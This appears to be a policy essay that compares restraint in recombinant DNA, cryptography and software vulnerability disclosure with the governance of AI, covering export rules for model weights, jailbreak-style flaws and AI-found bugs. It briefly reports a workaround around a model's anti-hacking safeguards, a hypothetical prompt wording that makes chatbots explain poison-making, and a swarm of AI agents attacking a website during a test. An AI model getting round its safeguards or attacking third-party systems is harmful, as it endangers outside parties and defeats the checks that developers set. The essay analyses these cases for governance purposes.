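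A similar call would be much harder to uphold for work that many people can already do. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared it irresponsible to use gene editing to start a pregnancy until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sent him to prison, a punishment his colleagues had no power to impose.

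### Recombinant DNA and machine learning compared

| Question | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | How machine learning differs |
|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | A small network of laboratories that a few scientists could reach through meetings and journals | Far too many people to reach this way, including hobbyists who never attend a conference |
| Who pays? | Mainly NIH in the United States, until companies arrived | Companies pay for nearly all the leading models |
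| Is there a control point? | The NIH grant, then local law | Academic grants don't reach frontier laboratories, and chips don't control models that people have already downloaded |
| Can others see a breach? | Only partly: the work fitted on a bench, and the UCSF breach emerged through rumours | Published work is easier to check, but training inside a company is at least as well hidden |
| What does restraint cost? | Seven months' delay to some experiments at first, and much more once the insulin race began | Companies could lose customers and their lead over rivals from the first day |
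| Can outsiders carry on? | Yes, including companies, foreign laboratories and the Soviet weapons programme | Also yes, but outsiders can start from a finished model instead of building a laboratory |

The difference in funding probably matters most. Biologists agreed on restraint before companies had much at stake, and the UCSF laboratory broke the rules once companies did. Machine-learning researchers would have to reach agreement while companies are already competing.

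Biologists could also make their basic material safer. A laboratory could use a weakened strain of *E. coli* for nearly all its work, and restoring the bacterium's strength would have taken deliberate effort for no benefit. By contrast, when a developer removes a dangerous ability from an open model, people who want that ability have a good reason to restore it.

Finally, the biologists were protecting themselves. A researcher who ignored the Berg letter might have been the first to fall ill, whereas someone who trains an add-on for making sexual deepfakes is in no danger from it.

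## Historical case: cryptography, 1975 to 2000

Some nuclear physicists and molecular biologists called for restraint in their own fields, but in cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers, the request came from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. Many researchers thought publishing was the responsible thing to do. The NSA obtained some voluntary restraint in the early 1980s, but by 2000 the government had given up most of its control over civilian cryptography.

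### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to write in code first had to share a secret key, for example by courier. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly choose the prime number 23 and the base 5. Alice secretly picks 6, divides 5⁶ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 15, does the same with 5¹⁵ and sends 19. Alice then divides 19⁶ by 23, Bob divides 8¹⁵ by 23, and both get the remainder 2, which is their key. An eavesdropper who sees 8 and 19 must work backwards to a secret number, which is easy here but impractical when the prime has hundreds of digits. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT added RSA, in which each person publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another secret for decrypting them.

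The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt ciphers it couldn't break. It regarded Diffie and Hellman's method as classified, though it accepted that they had used no secret material. Mathematicians at GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had already found the main ideas by 1974 but kept them secret until 1997.

### The letter, the secrecy orders and the grants

In July 1977, Joseph Meyer wrote from his home address to the IEEE, the engineering society, warning that papers at its upcoming symposium might expose the society and the speakers to prosecution under arms export law. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Academies, 1996) explains that a talk given in the United States could count as an export because the rules covered technical data as well as goods, and foreigners might be in the audience.

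The IEEE went ahead with the session at Cornell on 10 October, which featured work by Hellman and two of his students, according to Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Professors presented some students' papers so that their universities would give the presenters legal backing, and the government took no action. Meyer turned out to work for the NSA. Its director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency was trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own (Wallerstein, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, 1982).

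That same October, the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later the Patent Office ordered Davida to keep it secret. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he described its principles to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or means of appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government lifted both orders within the year.

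The NSA also tried to influence cryptography research through grants. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much American academic research, that publishing the likely results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security. The NSA offered to discuss supporting the work. The dispute reached the front page of the New York Times, according to Landau's *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*. The NSF funded Adleman anyway, but required him to submit any results that might need classifying and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected to the same clause for Rivest and negotiated different wording. It considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment.

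### Voluntary review of papers

Inman seems to have first wanted to compel researchers by law. A reader's comment on Schneier (2014), *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s*, quotes a Stanford Magazine article about his attempt to get a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. An NSA history called the bill "dead on arrival". In January 1979 Inman gave an unusual public speech asking researchers to discuss the problem with the agency.

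The American Council on Education then formed a study group of nine, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was needed. None of them had sought security clearance. In 1981 they recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send papers to the NSA and to a journal at the same time, and the agency would explain any objection as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals would remain free to ignore the result.

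By the time Wallerstein wrote in 1982, the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It saw a security problem in two, and everyone involved was satisfied with the solution to both. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so if the trial had run for eighteen months, at least three in ten of the field's papers had gone through review, which is substantial cooperation. But we can't tell whether the other papers were harmless or whether people with sensitive results didn't send them in.

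The NSA disliked the arrangement because journal reviewers could read a "blockbuster" paper before the agency had examined it. Davida, the only member of the group to dissent, objected that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge useful in real systems. He also feared that voluntary review would lead to compulsory review. It didn't, but the voluntary system became less effective as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students from the 1977 symposium. Somebody passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

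### PGP and the Clipper chip

The second dispute concerned software that ordinary people could use. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypts email. It soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors spent about three years investigating whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. Books could be exported without a licence, and volunteers in Europe later rebuilt a newer version of the program by scanning its printed source code.

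In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt phone calls with a strong cipher designed by the NSA, and two government agencies would each hold half of each chip's key. Police with legal authority could obtain both halves and listen. For this purpose, each chip sent a 128-bit field containing the call's encrypted key, the chip's identity and a 16-bit checksum. The receiving chip would not work unless the checksum was correct.

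Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994 that a user could defeat Clipper's key escrow. The checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random field would pass about once in 65,536 tries. The receiving chip would then accept the message, but the police would recover a useless key. Blaze's equipment needed about 40 minutes to find a field that passed, which is too long for most phone calls but not for email. His discovery embarrassed the government, but Clipper's larger problem was that few people wanted to buy a phone to which the government held the key.

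### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a paper about a cipher he had designed, along with its source code. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued in 1995. On 6 May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour. According to Global Freedom of Expression's summary, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), the court treated programming language as speech protected by the First Amendment, but stressed that not all software is expression. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought another case because he wanted to post encryption programs online for his course. In April 2000 a different appeals court agreed that source code is protected.

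These victories were incomplete. The first court withdrew its ruling to rehear Bernstein's case, but never reheard it because the government changed the rules. The court in Junger's case left open whether national security could still justify the controls. An earlier plaintiff, Phil Karn, lost in 1996. Officials had let him export a cryptography textbook, but not a disk containing the code printed in it.

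### What defeated the controls

For most of the 1990s, American companies could easily export encryption only with keys of about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days using idle time on about 120 computers. Foreign customers had little reason to buy such weak products. The methods for strong encryption were in published papers, so any competent programmer could implement them. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

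Commercial demand also gave researchers powerful allies. A contractor's report for the NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, had predicted that the cost of building strong cryptography into hardware would become almost negligible within five to ten years. Once people began shopping and banking online, software companies lobbied hard for the right to sell the same strongly encrypted products at home and abroad. In January 2000 the government allowed them to export retail encryption of any strength after a technical review, and let programmers post open source encryption code after only notifying officials.

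I think foreign supply and commercial demand mattered more than the courts. The government announced the change four months after the ruling for Bernstein. That ruling may have sped up the change, but the policy was already under review, and the ruling for Junger came after the new rules. Everything else depended on open publication, because without it neither foreign companies nor Zimmermann would have had the methods to work from.

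### Whose security

Cryptographers who resisted the NSA usually argued that they were responsible for the public's security, rather than that scientists may publish anything. Banks, doctors and dissidents needed protection, and they could trust a cipher only if experts had publicly tried to break it. Blaze's attack on Clipper supports this argument, because he worked outside the NSA and found a flaw in a system it had designed.

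The agencies also had a serious case. Wallerstein reports that some American code machines in use in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that the NSA was designing others to last until 2030. One paper could endanger equipment that would take decades to replace. Publication could also alert foreign governments to weaknesses in their own codes, ending a valuable source of intelligence. In the 1990s the police also argued that strong encryption could defeat a lawful wiretap on a kidnapper or terrorist. The people these losses would harm had no say in whether a professor published. The agencies also couldn't reveal their best evidence without causing the harm they feared.

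Outsiders still can't measure how much intelligence the agencies lost after 2000. We know more about the harm the controls did. Many programs kept the weak "export-grade" option long after nobody needed it, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick major websites and browsers into using it. On the public evidence, the cryptographers were right about civilian security. But they were partly lucky, because they couldn't have known how much intelligence their papers would cause the agencies to lose.

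### Export rules for model weights

The US government tried something similar with AI in January 2025, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule controlled exports of chips and of the weights of certain advanced closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies based in the United States and some allied countries could still export weights to most places, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.

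The rule exempted open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. These exemptions evidently drew on the experience with encryption, which had shown that controlling what people can get elsewhere achieves little. But each advance in open models would exempt more closed ones. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated in 2026, the control would have covered a typical closed model only briefly, depending on how officials measured power.

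The control on weights was never enforced. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations (Steptoe, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, 2025). In February 2026, officials submitted a rule to rescind parts of the original rule for White House review, then withdrew it two weeks later (*BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the control on weights (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The new rule instead restricts Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres.

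In between, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Another company had reported a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic couldn't sort users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the flaws found using this workaround were minor and that other public models could find them too. The department let selected organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*).

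Loveless (2026) puts the government's case well in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. If officials thought foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, it was cautious to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. Critics reply that the suspension achieved little while similar abilities were available elsewhere. Software companies made the same argument against export controls on encryption in the 1990s.

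It is also unclear what Anthropic would have exported. Someone abroad can query the model while its weights stay on a computer in the United States. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export is the weights, the running of the model or the ability itself. With PGP, the export was clearly the program, because a copy of it left the country.

### How far the comparison holds

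Encryption chiefly protects the person who uses it. A burglar can hide his messages with PGP but still has to break into the house himself, whereas a model that finds flaws in hospital networks can do part of an attacker's work. Defenders can use the same model to repair the networks, so publishing it might still be right, but the cryptographers' argument that publication makes the public safer doesn't automatically apply.

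Training a frontier model also costs far more than writing PGP did. Zimmermann could write PGP more or less alone, whereas a frontier model takes a company with enormous resources, so a government has few developers to watch before release. After release, however, copying the weights costs almost as little as copying PGP. Khawam (2026) therefore argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

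The legal precedent is weaker for weights too. Courts called source code speech because programmers read it to learn from one another, and nobody can read a model's weights that way. Printing the weights wouldn't work either. The open model Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, which would fill about a billion pages at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page. Developers of open models have a better argument in the export rules themselves, which exempt widely distributed software. A Harvard Law Review essay traces that exemption to the same constitutional value of free access to information.

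### Cryptography and machine learning compared

The answers to the six questions changed so much in twenty years that cryptography provides almost two precedents.

| Question | Cryptography around 1981 | Cryptography by 1999 | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | A few dozen researchers, mostly colleagues | Academics, companies and hobbyists worldwide | Far more people, with no list |
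| Who pays? | Largely universities, the NSF and a few companies | Companies, with much volunteer work | Companies, for nearly all leading models |
| Is there a control point? | Grants and patent orders, both weak | Export licences, which failed for published code | Chips and a few large developers, until weights are public |
| Can others see a breach? | Yes, once a paper appears | Yes for public code, though not always who exported it | Yes for papers and open weights, but hardly for private training |
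| What does restraint cost? | A short delay to a paper | Foreign sales and weaker security for users | Sales, a lead over rivals and useful services |
| Can outsiders carry on? | Yes, from published papers | Yes, and they sold strong products | Yes, though few can train a frontier model |

Having machine-learning researchers submit dangerous papers for review would recreate the 1981 system for cryptography. Wallerstein said that system was workable because of three unusual conditions: the field was tiny, the NSA used cryptography itself and so could judge the papers, and very few papers caused trouble. NeurIPS alone received 30,709 submissions in 2026. If reviewers flagged them at the NSA's rate of two in 46, they would have to settle about 1,300 disputed papers.

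## Historical case: disclosing software vulnerabilities

Someone who finds a security flaw in a widely used program has a more awkward choice than cryptographers had when deciding whether to publish their methods. The program's maker needs the details to repair the flaw, but criminals can use the same details to break in. Since about 2000, security researchers have increasingly practised coordinated disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it after an agreed time. They have followed this norm fairly well, although the field has no licensing board and anyone with a computer can enter it.

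### From secrecy to deadlines

In 1988 the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine, disabled thousands of computers. The US government then paid for CERT/CC, a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passed reports of flaws to software vendors. Until 2000 it issued public advisories only about flaws it considered particularly serious, according to IT World Canada's *U.S. centre steps up disclosure of security holes*. Many researchers thought vendors were leaving flaws unfixed for months because they had no publicity to fear. From 1993 researchers could post flaws on Bugtraq, an email list for "full disclosure", which meant that everybody received the details at once.

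Google (2010) summarised the arguments for telling the vendor first and for publishing the flaw immediately. Telling the vendor first lets it release a patch (a repair that users install) before attackers know where to look. But if attackers are already using the flaw, publishing it lets users protect themselves and puts pressure on the vendor. Google noted that there was no consensus on which policy was safer. Researchers could also benefit from publishing. In *Wearing Many Hats*, Goerzen and Coleman describe how hackers in the 1990s published flaws to establish themselves as experts whom companies could trust and employ.

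A hacker who called himself rain forest puppy offered a compromise. Vendors kept complaining that "we were never given a chance", so in June 2000 he announced the rules he would follow and encouraged others to adopt them (rain forest puppy, 2000, *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure*). The second version, preserved in ILIAS's *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, gave a vendor five days to reply and asked it to stay in touch at least every five days after that. A vendor that went silent could expect him to publish. He could follow these rules without anyone's agreement because he controlled what he published.

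CERT/CC moved towards the same compromise from the opposite position. *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (Hernan, 2000) announced that from 9 October CERT/CC would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It still refused to publish attack code, as Government Technology reported.

Other institutions made the norm easier to follow. In 1999 the non-profit MITRE began giving each known flaw a shared number, called a CVE, so that finders, vendors and users could tell they were discussing the same flaw. An ISO standard on disclosure followed in 2014. Companies began paying finders through bug bounties. HackerOne runs bounties for many companies. According to Vault, it had arranged repairs for more than 19,100 bugs and payments of $6.4 million by March 2016, which works out to about $335 per bug.

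In 2014, Google founded Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's own. The team gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it published the details. Google Project Zero (2019) explains that the team added a 14-day grace period after vendors pointed out that a monthly update might be due two days after the deadline. From 2021, if a vendor released a patch on time, the team also waited 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch.

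Researchers who found vulnerabilities still risked prosecution. Many organisations now promise "safe harbour", meaning they won't take legal action against researchers who follow their rules. NASS (2022), an association of American state officials, circulated a model policy that combines safe harbour with a promise to reply promptly. In May 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law.

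### The DNS repair of 2008

Early in 2008 the researcher Dan Kaminsky discovered a flaw in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into computers' numerical addresses. An attacker could use it to send people who typed their bank's name to a copy of the bank's website. The flaw was in the design of DNS, so most vendors' DNS software had it.

| Date in 2008 | Step |
|---|---|
| Early in the year | Kaminsky privately tells a few of the engineers who maintain DNS |
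| 31 March | Sixteen experts meet at Microsoft's headquarters and plan a joint repair |
| April to early July | Vendors write and test their patches in secret |
| 8 July | Vendors release the patches together; Kaminsky keeps the details back and asks others not to speculate for 30 days |
| 21 July | Another researcher publishes a good guess, and a security firm that knows the details briefly posts a confirmation |
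| Within days | Other people publish working attack code |
| 6 August | Kaminsky explains the flaw at a conference |

The vendors had 99 days to prepare after the March meeting, and by releasing their patches together they avoided exposing one another's customers. Kaminsky gave up some months of publicity but became famous, and nobody could blame him for a wave of thefts. Users had 13 days to install the patch before the details came out. The firm that posted the confirmation apologised. It faced no fine, but a firm known for leaking can expect colleagues to exclude it next time.

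### Whether publication speeds repair

Defenders of disclosure deadlines assume that the threat of publication makes vendors work faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) tested this by comparing how quickly vendors released patches before and after a flaw became public, using records from CERT/CC and the security company SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. In the 2010 journal version, they similarly estimated that disclosure raised the chance of a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

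If a vendor's chance of patching were the same every day, these two results would imply that instant disclosure cut the average wait from about 50 days to 21. In practice that chance varies, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the effect.

The researchers didn't choose at random which flaws became public, and attacks on a flaw can cause both early publication and a rapid repair, which would exaggerate the effect of publication. Factors other than pressure also influenced vendors, who responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC hadn't handled, perhaps because its staff had good contacts and sent useful analysis. A faster patch doesn't necessarily make users safer, since attackers can use the published details during the 21 days that remain before the patch. The study supports a credible deadline better than it supports instant publication.

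Vendors also don't all release their patches at the same time. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws that affected several vendors' products and found that the median gaps between the first and last patches ranged from 35 days to more than a year. The first patch can reveal the flaw to anyone who wants to attack the slower vendors' customers.

### When people ignore the norm

Some organisations have responded to vulnerability reports with legal action. In August 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a court order to stop three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare cards. A judge lifted the order ten days later, after the conference had ended, although the organisers had already handed out the slides. Some vendors don't reply to reports at all. The disclosure deadline is meant to pressure them into fixing the flaw, but if it passes without a fix, the flaw becomes public while their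 customers have no patch.

Coordinated disclosure has never had much power over people who prefer secrecy. A finder can instead sell a flaw to a government that wants to keep using it. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered a million dollars for a way to break into iPhones, about 3,000 times the average HackerOne payment, though most bugs are worth much less. The NSA used a flaw in Windows for years without telling Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, and in April a group that had obtained the agency's tools published them. In May criminals used the flaw to spread WannaCry, an attack that locked computers in British hospitals.

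### Reporting flaws in AI models

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a March 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre and more than thirty colleagues, argues that people who find flaws in general-purpose AI models lack most of these arrangements. Outsiders may not know whom to tell, or may fear that a company will sue them or close their account. The paper proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes with broad scope and safe harbour, and a shared system for sending a report to every developer it concerns.

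By 2026 the largest developers had parts of this. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* covers reports about the company's own systems, and the company has merged its separate reporting programme into a bug bounty on HackerOne. Under the bounty's terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them to reveal nothing without its written confirmation. That gives the company more control than CERT/CC gives a vendor, because the request sets no date after which researchers may go ahead, although the terms also refer them to HackerOne's general guidelines.

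The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a California law has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. These laws mainly concern harm that has happened or is imminent, so a developer may not have to report a flaw that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

### What doesn't carry over to AI

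Suppose a researcher finds a way of wording requests that gets chatbots from five companies to explain how to make a poison. She could report it and promise to publish in 90 days, but the companies may have no patch. They can block her wording and train the models to refuse similar requests, though another wording may work. If she publishes on day 90, she may help poisoners more than defenders.

One of the five models has open weights, so its developer can't recall the flawed copies and needed to look for flaws before release. The developer could have given testers early access or released the model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2.

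She also has to decide whom to tell. The same weakness may exist in hundreds of models that others have fine-tuned from the open one, and no list of them exists. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that developers tell one another about significant risks and the remedies they have found. This would help with an AI equivalent of the DNS flaw, but an arrangement among the large laboratories would leave out a hobbyist who maintains a popular variant.

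Suppose she instead discovers that the five models rank job applicants with African names lower than others with the same qualifications. The developers, the employers who use the models and the compilers of the training data all contributed, so she has no single vendor to set a deadline for, and some of them may deny that it is a flaw. She also has much less reason to wait, because publication gives an attacker almost nothing and lets applicants and regulators act. For many social harms, immediate publication is probably the better rule.

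### When models find the flaws

AI models can also find flaws in ordinary software, and in 2026 they found so many that they strained the norm. Its deadlines depended on a flaw usually staying secret while the vendor fixed it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that the researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online shop and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, according to its *Expanding Transparency*. In another case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo with the distributors of Linux, but other people who had made the same kind of discovery published theirs within hours.

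If other finders turn up at random, once every m days on average, the chance that nobody else finds the flaw within t days is:

e^(−t/m)

If someone else finds a flaw once a year on average, it has a 78% chance of staying secret through a 90-day disclosure deadline, but if someone finds it once a month, the chance is 5%. Cutting the deadline to 30 days raises that 5% to 37%, so someone else will still probably find the flaw before the deadline.

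On 13 November 2026 Project Zero dropped the extra 30 days it had allowed for installing patches. It will now publish a flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. That deadline will shorten to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 days from January 2028 (Help Net Security, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, 2026). The team argues that attackers can work out a flaw from its patch almost at once, so withholding the details gives users a false sense of secrecy. Three days later Anthropic shortened its own deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from January 2027 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*).

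The two companies disagree about whether severity should affect the deadline. Project Zero ignores it, because attackers are no more likely to discover a severe flaw than a mild one. I think this is nearly right. A severe flaw is more dangerous to keep secret, but it is also more dangerous to publish before it is fixed. Severity therefore justifies a shorter deadline only if vendors can fix severe flaws sooner. Arora and colleagues found that vendors did.

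Vendors warned Project Zero that a sudden change would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, and that strict deadlines could make them fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that software maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed every flaw her team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31.

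Anthropic's figures are less encouraging. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* gives the June totals as 1,596 reported and 97 patched, or about 6%. The share patched had therefore doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws had tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,460. Some of the later reports were only days old, and maintainers may have fixed other flaws without announcing it. Nearly two thirds of the reports had also gone out without a check by the outside firms that Anthropic uses, so some may be mistaken.

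Both sets of figures can be right, because a small team can fix a few flaws quickly and still fail to keep up with hundreds. Reports and enquiries to OpenSSL, whose software protects much of the web's traffic, rose from about nine a month to 70, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used project curl, says in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that worthless reports have given way to good ones, in numbers too large to manage. At GNOME, which makes a desktop for Linux, one man tracked every security report for more than five years. He shortened the project's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 in August and announced that he would stop taking new reports in November. In July nobody else was doing the job, according to Help Net Security's *AI-generated reports push GNOME to shorten its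 disclosure window* (2026).

This limits how far the older evidence on deadlines applies. The threat of publication works on a vendor that could repair a flaw but would rather do something else. It can't give a volunteer more hours, and if every report is urgent, she can no longer use the deadline to decide which flaw to fix first.

Companies that find flaws by machine have more money than most of the people who must repair them, which is a good reason to give the companies part of the work. The Atlantic Council argues that finding and reporting flaws will probably fail unless somebody also looks after the health of the projects. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* accepts some of this duty by promising to suggest fixes where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. A shorter deadline makes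 the second promise harder to keep, because somebody else may find the flaws that Anthropic holds back to spare a maintainer.

Deciding whom to warn is also becoming harder. After a two-month effort to repair flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites, OpenAI proposed a five-stage process. Maintainers would first confirm the flaw and build a fix, then warn organisations that protect many users, then governments, then a wider group of operators, and finally help everyone install the patch. Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) reports that OpenAI is still asking how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak. Each added recipient can protect more people, but the DNS repair showed that one careless firm can end the secrecy.

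### The six questions for software disclosure

Nobody can list everyone who looks for software flaws, but disclosure works without a list because its duties fall on whoever finds a flaw and whoever can fix it. Machine-learning researchers could adopt a similar rule for flaws in models, since it would cover newcomers as easily as professors.

Vendors fund much of the work on software vulnerabilities through salaries and bounties, volunteers do a lot of it unpaid, and some governments pay to keep flaws secret. In AI, the companies that fund the leading models also write the rules for reporting their flaws. No single party controls the disclosure of a software vulnerability. The finder controls publication and the vendor controls the patch, so each has something the other wants. That balance is weaker when an AI model's flaw has no patch, and it largely disappears once people have downloaded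 the model's weights.

Outsiders can usually see when someone who finds a vulnerability publishes it too early, but it was harder for them to see when a vendor ignored a report. Since July 2025, Project Zero has therefore announced, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, which vendor it told and when the deadline expires (Willis, 2025). Anthropic publishes a cryptographic hash of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that it hasn't changed the details. Secretly selling a vulnerability leaves no such record, and neither does a dangerous training run.

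Most people who find a vulnerability give up little by delaying publication, since they wait a few weeks and then receive credit and sometimes money. This is probably the main reason the norm has lasted. It also makes disclosure a poor precedent for asking a laboratory to abandon a profitable model, though a better one for asking it to wait.

Coordinated disclosure is meant to get a flaw repaired before outsiders use it. It was never meant to stop them from finding the flaw themselves, which AI has made much easier. A frontier laboratory whose new model is unusually good at hacking is in a similar position. It could let defenders use the model first, so that they can repair flaws in the months before open models catch up.

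## Recent cases: joint restraint by AI companies and their staff

A laboratory that lets defenders use a dangerous model first has to delay selling it, and its rivals may not wait. People in AI have been looking for ways to exercise restraint jointly since at least 2017, at first by signing statements.

### Statements and protests, 2017 to 2023

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, brought AI researchers to Asilomar, where the biologists had met in 1975. They adopted 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90% of participants supported. One was that teams should cooperate "to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards". Thousands of people signed, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Elon Musk. The biologists had named particular experiments in 1974, but nobody defined corner-cutting, so it would be hard to show that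 a signer had broken the principle.

Google's staff made a narrower demand in 2018. Under Project Maven, Google was supplying software to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to withdraw, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff that it wouldn't renew the contract, and it soon published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The employees changed Google's conduct for some years, but the Pentagon still got the software because other companies, including Palantir, carried on with Maven. Google dropped its ban on AI for weapons in February 2025.

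In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every laboratory to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no frontier laboratory announced a pause in response. Elon Musk signed it and announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. That account suits Anthropic, which kept training, but he is right that a pause's usefulness depends on the work people do during it.

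Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members fund safety research and have agreed to share information about threats and flaws. The arrangement is closer to coordinated disclosure than to a moratorium, since no member has to delay a model.

### The letter of July 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) worried that if AI automated AI research, each model could help build a better one faster than people could check it. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of AI development. The statement had 1,134 signers at launch (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder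 of Anthropic.

The signers didn't ask anyone to pause. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One signer, John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would create common knowledge, meaning that everyone would know the others saw the problem too. He also wanted laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Most of the forward-looking responsibility in the letter nevertheless falls on the government, and the signers promised nothing about their own work.

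### Pauses by single companies

That same month, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the website Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited this attack and early evidence that the company's next model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking skill. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*.

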